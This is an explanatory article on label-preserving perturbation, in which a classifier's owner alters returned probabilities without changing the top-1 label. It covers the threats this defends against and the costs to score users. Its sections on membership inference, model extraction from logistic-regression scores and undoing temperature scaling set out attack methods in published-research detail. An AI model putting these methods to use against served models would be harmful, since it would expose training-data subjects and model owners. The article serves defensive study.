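# Label-preserving perturbation of model outputs: changing a classifier's probabilities while guaranteeing its top-1 prediction

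## What a classifier returns, and why its owner might alter it

Label-preserving perturbation is a way of protecting a machine-learning classifier that outsiders can query. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the animal in them or product reviews by mood. Along with its best guess, it usually returns a probability for every class. These probabilities can help people find out who was in the training data, copy the classifier or fool it. To prevent this, the owner changes the probabilities before sending them out, but always keeps the same class as the most probable.

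Usually, a company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and lets customers send inputs over the internet, often for a fee per query. This is called machine learning as a service. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, credit it with giving firms access to good models that they lack the hardware or expertise to build. A classifier offered this way is called a served classifier, and customers can see its inputs and outputs but not its internals.

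### From an input to a label

Suppose a customer uploads a photograph to a classifier with four classes (dog, wolf, fox and cat). The last layer of the network computes one number per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. For this photograph, the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Logits are awkward to read, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and there are c classes, the probability of class i is

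yᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_c)).

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| Wolf | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Fox | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| Cat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The last column is the probability vector, y. Its entries are the scores, which much of the literature calls confidence values. They are never negative and sum to 1. The class with the largest score is the top-1 label, or argmax, which here is "dog". Softmax never reorders the classes, because a bigger logit always gives a bigger exponential. For many models, a score of 0.64 for "dog" does not mean that 64% of the photographs with that score show dogs.

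### What outsiders can do with the scores

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the model's training data. This can be a serious leak on its own. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the set has learned the diagnosis. The attack works because a model tends to give the correct class a higher score on its training examples than on new ones, especially if it has overfitted, meaning that it has learned the quirks of those examples as well as the general pattern. The simplest version, which *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) credits to Yeom and colleagues, sets a threshold and calls every record that scores above it a member. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) ran a more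 elaborate version against models they had built from 10,000 retail records on Google's and Amazon's services, and reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively. The Google model was so vulnerable because it classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. When they attacked a two-class Google model that did about equally well on training and new records, only 50.3% of the records they called members were in the training data, which is no better than guessing.

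Model extraction means training a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The label "dog" tells an attacker one fact about a photograph, while the full probability vector also shows, to several decimal places, that the picture looked rather like a wolf and hardly at all like a cat. For simple models, these probabilities are enough to make an exact copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed this for logistic regression in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. A two-class logistic regression model gives the score p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))), where x is an input made of d numbers, w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β. The attacker knows x and p, so each query yields one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries will almost always determine the whole model. On Amazon's service, the team used 650 queries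 in 70 seconds to extract a perfect match for a digit-recognition model of their own, which stood in for a victim's. The approach extends to neural networks. Without scores, each answer reveals only which side of a boundary x falls on, and the team's label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

The scores also help someone who wants to fool the classifier. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker has to search for the right change, and the scores guide that search. The attacker alters a few pixels of the dog photograph and queries again. If "dog" has dropped from 0.64 to 0.63, the attacker keeps the alteration; if it has risen, the attacker tries the reverse. The label stays "dog" throughout, so someone who sees only labels can't tell whether an alteration helped until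 the label changes. Done systematically, this amounts to estimating the slope of the score in every direction without seeing inside the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls such methods score-based attacks, and reports that recent black-box attacks, with or without scores, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It is less clear how often real criminals use such methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 uncertain cases. The people who made those inputs had cropped, masked and blurred their images without running any optimisation.

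An owner who worries about one of these threats has some reason to worry about the others. A thief with a working copy of the model can study it at leisure, and Wang and Luan (2026) note in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a successful extraction can enable an attacker to recover training data and craft adversarial inputs.

### What the attacker has to work with

All of this assumes only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but knows little or nothing else about the model. The form of the output varies. According to *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), most earlier work on membership inference assumed an interface that returns "part or all of the confidence vector". A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker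 who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Black-box access makes membership inference difficult because the attacker has no examples of what a member's scores look like on the served classifier. Shokri and colleagues got round this by inventing shadow models, which are imitations of the classifier that the attacker trains on data of the same kind. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can collect probability vectors, label them as member or non-member, and train an attack model to tell them apart. The attacker then applies the attack model to vectors from the real service.

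The attacker's data doesn't have to be very good. Shokri and colleagues replaced 10% of the features in the shadow training data for a set of location records with random values, and precision (the share of supposed members who really were members) fell from 0.678 to 0.666. For the retail records, they also tried using only synthetic data, which they built by querying the target until it returned a high enough score. This took an average of 156 queries per record. Precision was 0.896, compared with 0.935 with real data, though the attack now found only about half of the members.

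Training many shadow models takes a lot of compute if the target is large. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, got competitive results by training a single model on the scores that the target gives to records outside its training set, without needing to know the target's architecture. They also remark that the most effective attacks of the time usually relied on the model's confidence in the true label, which an owner can withhold or change.

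### What the owner can send back

The owner can keep returning the full vector of scores, return only the top-1 label, or choose something in between. Shokri and colleagues tested several of these options on a retail classifier with 100 classes, where membership inference from the full vector was right 92% of the time. The attack's accuracy stayed at 92% when the classifier returned only the three largest scores, and fell to 89% when every score was rounded to one decimal place. Returning only the label reduced it to 66%, which is still better than random guessing.

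Returning only labels would not serve customers who need the probabilities. A hard-label user acts on the top-1 label and ignores the rest, like a photo app that files a picture under "dog" whatever the score. A score user makes decisions that depend on the probabilities themselves, like a clinic that sends every scan scoring below 0.9 to a radiologist.

The remaining option is label-preserving perturbation, in which the owner replaces y with an altered vector, ỹ, that gives the same class the largest score. A crude way to do this is to raise the softmax temperature, dividing every logit by some number t before taking exponentials. With t = 5, the scores for the dog photograph become 0.33, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. "Dog" still has the largest score, but the scores are much closer together. On the retail classifier, a temperature of 5 lowered the accuracy of membership inference from 92% to 88%,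 and a temperature of 20 lowered it to 84%, without changing the classifier's own accuracy. These reductions are modest, given that the scores lose most of their everyday meaning. Researchers have since looked for alterations that hinder the attacker more for each unit of change.

To evaluate defences against model copying, Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) define utility loss as the average gap between the true responses and the altered ones that an honest user receives, and they compare defences only at equal utility loss. Without that rule, the best defence would be to return pure noise, which would stop copying but leave customers with nothing worth paying for. They also find that independent random noise gives little protection for the utility it loses, because an attacker can still rebuild the model from the noisy responses. To be effective, an alteration has to depend on the query.

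Any such defence also has to withstand an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Temperature scaling is easy to reverse. An attacker who learns that the owner divides the logits by 5 can raise each returned score to the fifth power and rescale the results to sum to 1, which recovers the original vector apart from rounding error. NIST classes adaptive attacks with white-box ones, though here the attacker needs only one number about the defence and nothing about the model's weights. NIST also reports that researchers working on adversarial inputs have repeatedly published defences that held up against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

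### Which services still return scores

When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed five machine-learning services in 2016, four of them (Amazon, Microsoft, BigML and Google) returned scores with the label, and only PredictionIO did not. Services still do this. Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service, classifies a document as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and returns the top label with all four scores. In the sample response in AWS's *Sentiment* guide, "positive" gets 0.95 and "negative" just under 0.01. The four sample scores add up to slightly more than 1, so they are not strictly a probability vector. AWS suggests that customers use the score to judge whether the result is accurate enough for their application. Customers who train their own classifiers on the service also get a score with each class name, according to AWS's *Comprehend / Client / classify_document* page. AWS has closed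 a few parts of Comprehend to new customers, including a two-class detector of unsafe prompts, but the other features continue as before, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*.

Google's image-recognition service returns each descriptive label with a score between 0 and 1, but its check for adult or violent content returns one of five grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely". According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* page, the grades are meant to keep results stable for clients when Google upgrades the model, a reason unrelated to attackers.

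OpenAI's free moderation service, which flags harmful text and images, returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. The example in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows the scores to more than a dozen decimal places. Because an image can be both violent and sexual, the scores are separate and need not sum to 1, so there is no single top-1 label to preserve. OpenAI warns that customers whose policies rely on the scores may have to recalibrate when the underlying model changes.

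Language models do not always return their probabilities. A chatbot picks each word or fragment of a word from a probability vector over its whole vocabulary, and Google Cloud documents a setting that returns the logarithms of those probabilities for the one picked and for the leading alternatives. However, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by the developer J_Kvt on Google's forum, complained that the newest models returned no log probabilities while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or deliberate.

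## What it means to guarantee the label

A defence guarantees the label if, for every input that anyone could send, the altered scores have the same top-1 label as the true ones. If y(x) is the true vector for an input x and ỹ(x) the altered one, the guarantee is

argmax ỹ(x) = argmax y(x) for every x,

and ỹ(x) must also be a valid probability vector.

This is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every x, including photographs unlike any in the training data and inputs designed by an attacker. No test set, however large, can establish that. If the defence draws random numbers, the label must stay the same for every possible draw. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) sets this standard for a defence against membership inference, on the grounds that losing even 1% of labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) imposes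 the same constraint in one version of a defence against model copying.

### The label-preserving region

The label-preserving region for "dog" is the set of all probability vectors in which no class scores higher than "dog". The regions for different classes have the same size and shape and meet only where classes tie for first place, so each region fills a quarter of the space of probability vectors when there are four classes and a hundredth when there are 100.

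Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two vectors in it stays inside it. If "dog" scores at least as high as "wolf" in both vectors, it also does so in any weighted average of them. An owner can therefore move the true vector any part of the way toward another vector with the same label without putting another class ahead.

The region has flat sides and corners. In *Extreme Points of the Credal Sets Generated by Comparative Probabilities*, Miranda and Destercke worked out the corners for any set of probabilities defined by rules like "A is at least as probable as B". Each corner splits the probability equally among some of the classes and gives the rest zero. In the region for "dog", those classes must include "dog", since otherwise another class would be more probable. Every other class can be in or out, so K classes give 2^(K−1) corners, which is eight for four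 classes and 512 for ten.

Any vector in the region is a weighted average of corners. Suppose a second photograph gets the scores y = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) for dog, wolf, fox and cat. This vector equals

0.2 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (½, ½, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) + 0.2 × (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

### How far the scores can move

Suppose the owner adds noise n to the scores, with entries that sum to zero so that the total stays at 1. "Dog" stays ahead of another class j as long as

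n_j − n_dog < y_dog − y_j.

The right-hand side is smallest when j is the runner-up, where it equals the margin m. The left-hand side can't exceed |n_j| + |n_dog|, which is at most the L1 norm of the noise. So noise with an L1 norm below m can't change the label. By the same reasoning, the label can't change if every score changes by less than m/2.

In the example, m is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The most damaging noise takes 0.10 from "dog" and gives it to "wolf". This produces a tie, (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05), at an L1 distance of 0.20, and any further step in that direction changes the label. An owner who doesn't control the direction of the noise therefore can't guarantee the label beyond a distance of 0.20.

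The same rule works for logits, with the gap between the top two logits in place of m. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a paper on rounding errors in language models, states that the top choice can't change if twice the largest logit change is smaller than the gap. The logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, here ln(0.50/0.30) or about 0.51, so every logit can move by up to 0.25 without changing the top choice. The rule is usually stricter than necessary, because the largest change rarely falls on one of the top two candidates.

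*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports a test of the probability version of the rule on text classifiers, whose scores shifted slightly depending on which other requests the server processed at the same time. In all 375 cases where the label changed, the margin was at most twice the shift in probability, as the rule requires. Only 56.5% of the inputs that met this condition changed label, so although a margin of more than twice the shift guarantees the label, a smaller one doesn't mean the label will change.

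An owner who chooses the direction can move the probabilities much further. The L1 distance from y is greatest at one of the region's corners, so checking all eight finds the maximum.

| Classes that share the probability | Corner | L1 distance from y |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Dog, wolf | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 0.40 |
| Dog, fox | (½, 0, ½, 0) | 0.70 |
| Dog, cat | (½, 0, 0, ½) | 0.90 |
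| Dog, wolf, fox | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) | 0.43 |
| Dog, wolf, cat | (⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓) | 0.63 |
| Dog, fox, cat | (⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.93 |
| All four | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0.60 |

The furthest corner is (1, 0, 0, 0), at five times the distance within which any noise is guaranteed to preserve the label. It is also the only corner where "dog" has the highest probability without a tie.

Distance from y is therefore a poor indicator of whether the label stays the same. The vector (0.39, 0.41, 0.15, 0.05) is only 0.22 away from y and has a different label, while (1, 0, 0, 0) is 1.00 away and has the same one. Defences need a separate distortion budget, ε, because the label constraint alone would let an owner return (1, 0, 0, 0) for every photograph of a dog. This budget can be less strict than the label constraint. Jia and colleagues keep the label in every answer but limit only the expected distortion, so a single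 answer can exceed the budget.

### Four ways to enforce the guarantee

The simplest method is for the owner to draw noise of any kind and shrink it until its L1 norm is below the margin m. If adding the noise makes some scores negative, the owner sets them to zero and divides all the scores by their new total. Neither step can put another class ahead. This method leaves almost no room for noise when the margin is small. If "dog" has 0.41 and "wolf" 0.40, the absolute changes must add up to less than 0.01, whereas with scores of 0.98 and 0.01 they can add up to almost 0.97.

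An owner who controls the direction can search the whole region for the vector that hinders the attacker most while keeping the label and staying within the distortion budget. Orekondy and colleagues look for the corner that would most mislead someone training a copy, then move y towards it until the budget runs out. Because the region is convex, no class can get a higher probability than "dog" along the way. Trying every corner is quick with ten classes, but with 200 classes there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ corners, so the search has to skip nearly all of them.

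Another option is an order-preserving function, which changes the scores but not their order. *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues, 2020) gives a recipe that covers every continuous function of this kind. It sorts the logits, replaces each positive gap between neighbours with any positive gap, leaves gaps of zero alone, and puts the classes back in their original places. The new gaps can vary from one input to the next. A simpler option is to apply the same increasing function to every class's logit. Using different functions for different classes can change the label. For example, halving the logit for "dog" while leaving "wolf" alone would turn logits of 3 and 2 into 1.5 and 2, changing the label from "dog" to "wolf".

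When a neural network has learned the function, it can be hard to tell whether the function always increases. One solution is to have the network compute the function's slope, force the slope to be positive and integrate it numerically, but this slows down every query. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, avoid the integration by training a second network to undo the first. A continuous function with an inverse must either always rise or always fall, and a falling one would do badly in training because it reverses the ranking. However, training checks only approximately, and at a limited number of points, that the second network undoes the first. Their goal is to keep the label unchanged for all possible logits, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't formally guarantee this, although it maintained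 accuracy in every experiment they ran.

Finally, the owner can alter the scores by any method, compare the two labels, and send the true vector if they differ. This takes one comparison per query, but the owner will send some answers unaltered, and these will tend to be the ones with small margins. Jia and colleagues need a check like this because their optimiser penalises a changed label without ruling it out. When the check fails, their algorithm goes back to the vector from the previous round. The owner can also repair a vector whose label has changed. A simple method that Jia and colleagues use for comparison draws an arbitrary probability vector and swaps its largest entry into the top class's position.

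### Why Gaussian noise gives only a probability

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, which has no maximum. However small the noise usually is, there is always some chance of a draw large enough to change the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, calculate this chance for a defence that adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each logit. With two classes whose logits differ by g, the noise in the difference has standard deviation √2σ, so

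P(label changes) = Φ(−g / (√2σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

A logit gap of g = 1 corresponds to scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 then changes the label 7.9% of the time. Halving σ reduces this to 0.23%, or about 2,300 changed labels in a million such queries. With K classes, the probability of keeping the label falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as σ grows, and it is below 1 whenever σ is above 0. The owner can guarantee the label by limiting the size of every draw to just under half the logit gap, but then the noise is no longer Gaussian.

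### What the guarantee does not cover

Orekondy and colleagues use "accuracy-preserving" to mean that the top-1 label never changes, which is stronger than the phrase's literal meaning. A defence that keeps every label also keeps the accuracy on every test set, but accuracy can stay the same even when labels change. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, and a defence changes 200 of its labels, making 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. The classifier's accuracy is still 90%.

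The guarantee means that the original and returned scores for a single input have the same top label. It does not make that label correct. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, the returned scores will still rank "dog" highest. The guarantee also does not make the classifier robust to changed inputs, which would require a dog photograph and a slightly altered copy to get the same label. If an attacker finds an altered copy that the classifier labels "wolf", the owner must return "wolf" to keep the guarantee.

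Some customers need more than the top-1 label. An app that shows its three best guesses depends on the order of the runners-up, and the vector (0.50, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30) keeps "dog" in first place but reverses the other three classes. Rahimi and colleagues note that a function has to be order-preserving to keep the top k classes for every k. This is much more restrictive than keeping the top-1 label. Four classes have 24 possible rankings, so the vectors with any one ranking fill only 1/24 of the space, compared with a quarter for a given top-1 label. According to Miranda and Destercke, the region for a full ranking of K classes has only K corners, so here it has four, compared with eight for the top-1 region.

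The guarantee doesn't preserve calibration either. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, 70% of its answers with a top score of 0.7 should be correct. Raising every top score to 1 would keep all the labels but leave any classifier that makes mistakes overconfident. Other changes can keep the labels and improve calibration, and temperature scaling is the best-known example.

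### Temperature scaling

Dividing all the logits by a number t can hinder an attacker or help people who use the scores, depending on t. It is a crude defence, and researchers mostly use it to correct overconfident classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician D. R. Cox proposed in 1958. Researchers usually choose the t that makes the true labels most probable on a fresh set of labelled examples. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhao, Zhan and Shen found that dividing by a t chosen this way cut the average gap between a classifier's scores and its accuracy from 12.83 percentage points to 2.77. Their own method cut it to 0.39, with no loss of accuracy.

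Any positive t keeps the label, because dividing every logit by the same positive number can't reorder them. The owner can even use a different t for each input. With t = 2, the example vector becomes (0.38, 0.29, 0.21, 0.12). Its L1 distance from the original is 0.25, and arbitrary noise of that size could change the label.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes the label. Any method that multiplies the logits by a matrix, adds constants and never changes the label gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling for some t. They also note that, of all the probability vectors with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is not true in general for other distances, so an owner with an L1 budget may find a better alteration.

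As t grows, the scores approach a uniform distribution, in which every class ties. They never reach it, but a customer may not be able to see the difference. For the first dog photograph, with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 100 gives scores of 0.254, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.246. "Dog" still has the highest score, but all four scores round to 0.25 at two decimal places.

### Ties, rounding and near-ties

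When two classes tie for first place, papers differ on what counts as "the same label". Mattei and Loureiro define the argmax as the set of all classes with the highest score, so creating or breaking a tie counts as a change. Orekondy and colleagues include ties in a label's region, so (½, ½, 0, 0) is in the regions for both "dog" and "wolf". Rahimi and colleagues require a function to keep every existing tie, and they sort tied classes by a fixed priority order.

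These differences matter because the customer's software has to pick one label. If the owner turns a narrow lead for "dog" into an exact tie, a program that takes the first of the highest scores may file the picture under "dog", while one that takes the last files it under "wolf". If the owner only bans ties, an optimiser may get closer and closer to a tie without ever reaching a best answer, so it is easier to require a minimum lead, such as 0.001. If the true scores are tied, the owner needs a rule for choosing the label, or can send the label separately from the scores, as Amazon Comprehend does.

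Rounding can also create ties, although it never reverses the order of two scores. For example, 0.344 and 0.336 both become 0.34 when rounded to two decimal places. When rounding to one decimal place, a margin above 0.1 prevents ties. With many classes, rounding can turn every score into zero. This happens at one decimal place if, for example, a classifier with 100 classes scores them all below 0.05 for some input. The output then has no top-1 label and is not a valid probability vector.

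Rounding during computation can also change a classifier's label, even when nobody has altered the scores. *Same Text, Different Prediction* measures how often labels changed in classifiers running in bf16, a compact 16-bit number format, when the other requests in the batch changed. Labels changed for 30.6% of inputs with a margin below 0.01, but for only 0.18% of those with a margin of 0.25 or more. Changes were more common with more classes, because the probability is spread more thinly and margins tend to be smaller. In a five-class sentiment test, 6.2% to 7.8% of the labels from generative models changed, a larger share than in a two-class test, even though the logits moved only about half as far.

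More precise arithmetic makes such changes much rarer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that, in a language model, the smallest rounding increment was 8 times as large in bf16 as in fp16, another 16-bit format, and 8,192 times as large in fp16 as in the 32-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, the model's choice of word fragment never changed in 32,640 steps.

When two labels are nearly tied, a customer who sends the same photograph twice may get "dog" once and "wolf" once, even from a service with no defence. A defence can only guarantee that the label matches the scores the classifier computed for that request, so the owner has to take the label and the altered scores from the same run. The final check should use the numbers exactly as the customer will receive them. In bf16, for example, 0.401 and 0.4005 round to the same number, so sending the scores in that format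 can turn a narrow lead into a tie.

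## Who is protected by an unchanged label, and who is not

The argument for the guarantee is that if a customer acts only on the top-1 label, and the defence never changes that label, then the defence can't change anything the customer does. For example, a photo app that files pictures by label will build the same albums however badly the defence distorts the scores.

The only remaining drawback is delay. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) points out that a defence that runs an optimisation for every query responds more slowly, which could be a problem for a self-driving car on a highway, for example.

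### Why equal accuracy is not enough

An owner could make the weaker promise that accuracy will stay the same, which still lets labels change. If a hospital's classifier gets 90% of 10,000 scans right, a defence could make 200 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, and accuracy would still be 90%.

| | Right with the defence | Wrong with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 8,800 | 200 |
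| Wrong without it | 200 | 800 |

Altogether, 400 patients get a different answer, and 200 of those answers are worse. The damage may also fall on one group. If all 200 new mistakes are among 1,000 patients over the age of 80, and all 200 corrections are among the rest, accuracy for the older group drops from 90% to 70% while everyone else's rises to 92%. The guarantee rules this out, and it also means that any test of the labels the hospital ran before the owner added the defence is still valid.

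Most of the evidence on this comes from model updates, where a company replaces one classifier with another. Predictive churn is the share of predictions that change. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) describes how an update can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unpredictably. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. This limit is loose, since two classifiers that are each 90% accurate could disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of their answers.

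A negative flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of the test images right but disagreed on 10.4%. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, swapping one copy for the other would introduce new mistakes on 5.2% of the images. According to Yan and colleagues, companies update trained models only sporadically because such mistakes can break software that relies on the classifier's output.

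Compressing a language model to save memory disturbs its answers in much the same way as noise. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression usually moved accuracy by no more than two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The two kinds of switch nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer that changes may just become a different wrong answer. This is because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins and so change more easily. In one large model, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, and one 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. A defence that adds noise can benefit from the same cancellation. Wang and colleagues note that noise sometimes pushes a misclassified input onto its true label, so accuracy doesn't have to fall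 as the noise grows.

Even identical accuracy is poor evidence that the answers are the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Accuracy was exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Singh warns that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in a test that small.

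Some label changes do no harm. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats changes from wrong to right as ideal and changes between two wrong answers as benign. Guaranteeing the top-1 prediction prevents these changes as well as harmful ones.

### How much label loss is too much

Jia and colleagues measure the harm to hard-label users as label loss, the share of queries for which the defence changes the label. They fear that a label loss of 1% may be too much for finance and healthcare. At that rate, the defence would change 10,000 labels in every million queries.

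They offer no data on what banks or hospitals tolerate, and a hospital that accepts an ordinary model update may already be accepting far more than 1% of changed labels, as the two image classifiers with equal accuracy suggest. But a hospital can test an update before adopting it and expects better answers in return. A defence that changes labels at random benefits the model's owner and the people in the training data, not the hospital. Finance and healthcare are also awkward examples for a defence that preserves only the label, because lenders and doctors often need to know how likely an outcome is.

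Defences without the guarantee can change far more than 1% of labels. Jia and colleagues tested one called model stacking, in which two classifiers each process the input and a third combines their outputs. The three train on separate sets of records, which makes the system less likely to memorise any one record. Stacking reduced membership inference to guessing or close to it on all three datasets, but it changed 56.3%, 37.9% and 18.3% of the labels.

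Some of those changes may have been corrections. Half of the test records came from the training set, and the original classifiers got almost all of these right, but they got only 60%, 52% and 72% of the new records right. From these figures we can estimate the minimum number of right answers that stacking made wrong, by assuming that it also changed every wrong answer.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Wrong before stacking (approx.) | Turned from right to wrong (at least, approx.) |
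|---|---|---|---|
| Location check-ins, 30 classes | 56.3% | 19.8% | 36.5% |
| Texas hospital records, 100 classes | 37.9% | 24.2% | 13.7% |
| Tissue images, 8 classes | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.8% |

Honest customers probably send few training records, so the figures for ordinary queries could be different.

Adversarial regularisation is less disruptive. It trains the classifier both to classify accurately and to resist a membership inference attack. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found that it cut test accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6% on shopping records and from 52.3% to 46.4% on the Texas hospital records. So at least 4.3% and 5.9% of the test predictions went from right to wrong, and more if any went from wrong to right. Song and Mittal got about the same protection, at similar accuracy, by stopping ordinary training early. MemGuard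 left test accuracy unchanged on both datasets on which Song and Mittal tested it.

### When the label is not the decision

An unchanged label does not protect customers who also act on the scores, as they often do. Suppose a clinic's classifier gives a scan the scores (0.95, 0.05) for benign and malignant. The clinic refers every patient whose malignant score is 0.10 or more, so this patient goes home. If a defence changes the scores to (0.55, 0.45), the label is still "benign", but the clinic now refers the patient. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A patient with scores of (0.85, 0.15) should get a referral, but if the defence changes them to (0.95, 0.05), the clinic sends the patient home, and the label is again unchanged.

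The threshold of 0.10 follows from treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as referring a healthy patient. If the probability of cancer is p, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 9p and a referral has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral is better when 9p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.10. Following the top-1 label means using a threshold of 0.50, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. For the first patient, if the original scores were accurate, the defence raises the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.95.

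The owner could also promise to keep the malignant score on the same side of 0.10. But another clinic may use 0.05 or 0.20, and an owner who protected every possible threshold couldn't change a two-class score. A simpler fix would be to train the classifier to predict "refer" or "don't refer", counting a missed cancer as a worse error than an unnecessary referral. The clinic would then be a hard-label user, and the guarantee would protect it.

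Some customers use the top score to decide when to abstain from relying on the classifier. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, test confidence as one of several warning signs that an updated language model has got worse on a particular question. A customer could send the flagged questions to a human reviewer or back to the old model.

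Some systems depend on how scores compare across inputs. Suppose three scans have top scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and a radiologist has time to check only one. The radiologist would naturally choose the third. If a defence changes the scores to 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, the radiologist still picks the third. If it changes them to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70, the radiologist picks the first, which least needs checking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which studies systems that can decline to answer, notes that the usual ways of recalibrating scores can't fix a bad ranking because they keep the scores in the same order. An order-preserving function of the kind that Rahimi and colleagues describe can still change the ranking across inputs, because it preserves only the order of the classes for each input.

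**Unfamiliar inputs.** A classifier whose only labels are "dog", "wolf", "fox" and "cat" has to give one of them to a photograph of a tractor. The scores might be (0.35, 0.25, 0.22, 0.18), and a customer who rejects anything below 0.5 would reject the answer. If a defence changes the scores to (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the customer accepts "dog", which was already the top label and already wrong. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives detecting unfamiliar inputs as an example of why customers need more than the label.

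**Ensembles.** A customer can also combine several classifiers by averaging their outputs. Yan and colleagues found that this cut negative flips between two versions of an image classifier from 6.44% to 1.70%, although each ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model. Suppose one service gives "dog" 0.90 and "wolf" 0.10, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The averages are 0.60 and 0.40, so the customer's answer is "dog". If the first service changes its scores to 0.55 and 0.45, its label is still "dog", but the averages become 0.425 and 0.575 and the customer's answer changes to "wolf". This customer acts on a single label but is still a score user. The customer could avoid the problem by taking a vote among the labels from three or more services.

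### How badly calibrated the scores can get

Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's scores are from its actual accuracy. The usual method groups predictions by their top score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows how large this error can get without changing any label. In the paper's attacks, an outsider alters the inputs, but the limit it derives applies equally to an owner who alters the outputs.

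The worst case gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer the lowest score that still wins, which is just above 1/K with K classes. If the accuracy is q, the error is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K.

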